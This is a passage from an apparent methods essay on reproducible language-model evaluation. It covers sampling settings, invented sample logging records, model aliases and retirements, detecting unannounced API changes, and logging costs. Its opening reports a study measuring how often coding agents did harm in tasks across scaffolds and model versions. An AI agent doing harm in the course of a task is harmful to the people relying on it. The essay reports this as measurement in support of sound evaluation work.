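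A difference between two scaffolds in this study therefore reflects their settings as well as their tools and instructions. The main score is the percentage of tasks on which the agent did harm in at least one of four runs. It counts only tasks whose twin the agent always completed. GLM-5.3 scored 28.4 percent in Mini-SWE-agent at temperature 0, and 77.0 percent in Codex at the provider's default temperature. Temperature can't explain all the differences between scaffolds, because Qwen3.5-27B ran at 0.6 in every scaffold and its scores still ranged from 81.0 to 92.4 percent.

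Comparisons between model generations have the same problem, but here the newer model still scored lower when both models were set to the same effort. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a lower effort than GPT-5.5 and scored 6.8 points lower. In Mini-SWE-agent, where both ran at medium, it scored 7.6 points lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 36.5 points lower than Opus 4.6 in Mini-SWE-agent, where only the newer model had thinking turned on, and 31.9 points lower in Claude Code, which requested high effort for both.

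In an extra test of Opus 4.8, turning on thinking lowered the share of harmful runs from 27 to 23 percent. Feng and colleagues caution that the temperature changed at the same time. But these requests went through OpenRouter, and if OpenRouter ignored the temperature, as it does for Opus 4.7, only the thinking setting changed. We can't tell from a record of the request, because it doesn't show which settings the server applied.

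### Two sample records

Both records below are invented. Each covers 100 items in the same format as the refusal item, with ten replies per item. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and it changes if any character in the file changes.

The first run uses an open model on the researcher's own machine.

| Field | Sample value | Error it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Qwen3.8-27B, revision 4e1c9a7 | A changed or different copy of the model |
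| Precision | BF16 weights, activations and cache | An unnoticed quantized copy |
| Chat template | Hash 7b20f3 | An edited template, or one from another model |
| Rendered prompt | Full string and token IDs for every item | A doubled start token, a missing reply marker, added text |
| Generation file | Hash c55e01; temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, top-k 20 | Defaults that nobody chose |
| Sampling values sent | Temperature 1, top-p 1, top-k off, min-p off, repetition penalty 1 | Truncation that hides rare replies |
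| Seed | A different number for each reply | Ten copies of one reply counted as ten samples |
| Limits | 32,768 output tokens; 65,536 context; 20 minutes | A limit too low for the hardest items |
| Stop reasons | 997 stop tokens, 3 output limits | Truncated replies scored as refusals |
| Engine | vLLM 0.23.0, with the full launch command | Defaults that changed in an upgrade |
| Hardware and driver | Two A100 GPUs; driver 590.48; CUDA 13.1 | Different rounding on another machine |
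| Parallelism and load | One copy of the model per GPU; 32 requests at a time | Flips caused by batching |
| Harness | Commit 91d0be2, no uncommitted changes | Code that differs from the published version |
| Dates | December 1, 2026, 14:02–15:10 UTC | Replies from before and after a fix in one dataset |
| Raw outputs | 1,000 replies with token IDs | Errors in extraction or retokenization |
| Parser and grader | Parser commit; grader's model, prompt and settings | A score that changed because the scorer did |

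The recorded revision should cover the whole model folder, not just the weights. In the discussion *Update generation_config.json*, chriswritescode proposed changing a released model's generation file to stop the model from looping on SGLang, then closed the proposal. If the developer had accepted the change, anyone downloading the latest version would have received the same weights with new sampling defaults.

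With a closed model, several of these rows are out of reach, and the exact request and response have to replace them.

| Field | Sample value | Error it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested | `claude-fable-5-2` | A comparison that used the wrong version |
| Model that answered | The name in each response | Replies from a fallback model |
| Provider and address | Anthropic's own API, no aggregator | A switch between providers |
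| Client and API versions | Both version numbers and any optional headers | Settings that an upgrade removed |
| Raw request | Full body of each request, without the key | A setting lost before it reached the provider |
| Sampling and seed | None sent | A claim of "temperature 0" that was never true |
| Reasoning effort | High, sent explicitly | A default that differs between models |
| Output limit | 64,000 tokens | Thinking that leaves no room for an answer |
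| Token counts | 74 input tokens for item 1, the same in all ten requests | Added text or a changed tokenizer |
| Stop reasons | 941 normal, 52 refusals with their categories, 7 output limits | Classifier blocks mistaken for the model's choices |
| Retries and errors | 12 retries, all after rate-limit errors | Replies that the harness discarded because of their content |
| Request IDs and times | One per request, in UTC | An outage or server bug on particular days |
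| Raw outputs | Full responses, including thinking blocks | Parser errors; reasoning lost between turns |
| Parser and grader | As in the first record | As in the first record |

A researcher can fill in much of either record by keeping the settings in files. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* describes an option that reads the server's settings from a file, and Inspect's `--run-config` does the same for an evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, describes a file format in its *Eval Set Config Reference* that also covers the packages to install and the code repositories. In Inspect, options typed on the command line override the file, so the command belongs in the record too.

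### What the logging tools save

Inspect writes a log for every run. The header lists the task, the requested settings, package versions, any custom API address and the code's Git commit, with a flag for uncommitted changes. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the log also records any settings changed during the run. For each sample, it includes the messages, reply, scores, token use, errors, times and fallbacks.

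By default, Inspect saves the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. UK AISI's *Log Files* recommends `--log-model-api` to keep them all. Either way, the log includes request IDs for most major providers, except in batch mode. When an open model runs on a separate server, the server applies the chat template, and the log has no documented field for the formatted string, the template's hash or the server's GPU driver. Retrying a failed run reuses its finished samples, so one log can mix replies from different weeks, which is visible in the samples' start times.

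If the user names an output folder, EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness saves a results file with the model arguments, random seeds, Git commit, template hash and a description of the GPU, driver and libraries. This description covers the computer that runs the harness, so the hardware listed is wrong if the model runs on another server. The harness saves individual replies only if the user sets `--log_samples`.

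Documentation can't fill the gaps afterwards. Inspect's options page lists Anthropic among the providers that accept top-k, while UK AISI's *inspect_ai.model* leaves it out.

### Names that move and models that disappear

Some model names are aliases that the developer redirects to new models over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) has four entries for new versions behind the name `chat-latest` between May 5 and August 6, 2026. A study that used this name all summer would have mixed several models. A dated name, such as `gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06`, keeps pointing to the same snapshot after the developer redirects the short name.

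A provider can change the software around a model even when the model's name is fixed. In February 2026, OpenAI changed its inference software so that GPT-5.2 ran about 40 percent faster with the same weights. In March, it corrected a bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images and expected some results to improve. Researchers who had recorded the dates of their runs could check whether their image experiments included runs from both before and after the fix.

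Defaults can also change between models. Reasoning effort defaulted to medium on GPT-5, to none on GPT-5.1 and to medium again on GPT-5.5. A script that ran both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 with effort unset would have compared GPT-5 with reasoning to GPT-5.1 without it.

Once a company retires a closed model, nobody outside the company can rerun it. OpenAI removed DALL·E 2 and 3, its older image models, in May 2026, and in June it announced the end of its evaluation platform. When a retirement notice appears, researchers should export any stored results and run the old and new models on the same items while both are available. They can rescore saved replies later, but they can't ask the retired model new questions. If a claim has to remain testable for years, the study should include an open model.

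### Watching an API for change

Unlike the changes above, some changes aren't listed in a changelog. A researcher can detect them by sending the same probe prompts throughout the experiment and comparing the results. The probes should resemble the experiment's items and include some near the boundary between refusal and compliance, where a small change is easiest to see.

The input token count is the easiest signal of a change to check. It should be constant for a fixed prompt, so a difference of even one token means that the template, the tokenizer or the way tokens are counted has changed. New weights alone don't affect the count, so to detect them the researcher has to compare reply lengths, stop reasons and labels.

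Suppose the probes produce 200 replies a day, and a third of them are "yes". Comparing two days has an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of about 13 percentage points, and comparing two weeks has the same chance of detecting a shift of about 5. Rare corruption is easier to detect if it is visible in individual replies. During Anthropic's 2025 server bugs, for example, some replies contained stray characters. If 1 percent of replies contain such characters, a day's 200 replies have an 87 percent chance of including at least one that does.

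Repeated testing also produces false alarms. Even if nothing changes, sixty daily tests at the 5 percent level have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one. Dividing the threshold by the number of planned tests prevents most false alarms. After an alarm, the researcher should rerun part of each condition before combining old and new data.

There is little evidence on how often APIs change without notice. The best-known test with fixed questions compared GPT-4's March and June 2023 versions, but OpenAI had named both, so the test did not measure unannounced changes. Its formatting problem is a good reason to save the full probe replies as well as their scores.

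### How much papers report, and what fuller records cost

Good counts of how often papers report these settings are hard to find. Epoch AI writes that organisations running benchmarks often leave out the prompt and temperature. For one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the published GPQA-Diamond score was 65 percent, but Epoch AI measured 55 percent over 16 runs. It suspected that the settings differed but could not identify which ones. This 10-point gap is much larger than any in its later comparison of eight models.

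Short descriptions can also be incomplete. Klerings and colleagues sampled 16 models with "model specific generation parameters" and refer readers to an appendix. That is reasonable, but anyone repeating the experiment needs the values themselves, because the files they come from can change.

Storage space is rarely a good reason to log less. A thousand replies of 10,000 tokens each take up about 40 megabytes as text. Agent logs take up more space because each request repeats the conversation so far. If an agent adds 2,000 tokens in each of 100 turns, the final conversation has 200,000 tokens, but the raw requests contain 10.1 million. Inspect now stores repeated messages once and compresses the rest, which made typical agent logs about ten times smaller. Even the nine billion tokens of traffic in *V3AST-Bench* would fit in about 36 gigabytes.

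Confidentiality is a stronger objection. Published logs can put test questions into future training data, so Epoch AI requires visitors to solve a CAPTCHA before opening its logs. It shows FrontierMath logs for only ten public questions and withholds the logs for another test because of copyright. The model provider may also keep a copy of the questions. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5.2 and rejects API requests from organisations without it. A team with secret test questions has to accept that retention or choose another model.

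Safety experiments can also produce replies that would help an attacker. The researcher can restrict access to the full text and publish the settings, labels, counts and a hash of each reply, so that a later auditor can confirm the text has not changed. The researcher should add a secret random string to short replies before hashing them, because otherwise anyone could guess a reply such as "No." and hash it to check. Because outsiders can't check the full text for parser errors, another team should rescore a sample under the same restrictions.

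### A minimum for a short project

I would keep at least the following, even for an experiment that takes an afternoon:

1. An explicit value for every setting that the endpoint accepts, including effort and the output limit.
2. One raw request and response from each condition. For an open model, also the formatted prompt and the revision of the model folder.
3. Every full reply, with its stop reason, token counts, time and the name of the model that answered.
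4. The code's commit, a list of installed packages and the exact command, with keys removed.
5. The parser, and the grader's model, prompt and settings.
6. Ten probe prompts, sent several times at the start and again at the end.
7. A sentence in the paper with the model's full name, the provider, the dates and the settings left at their defaults.
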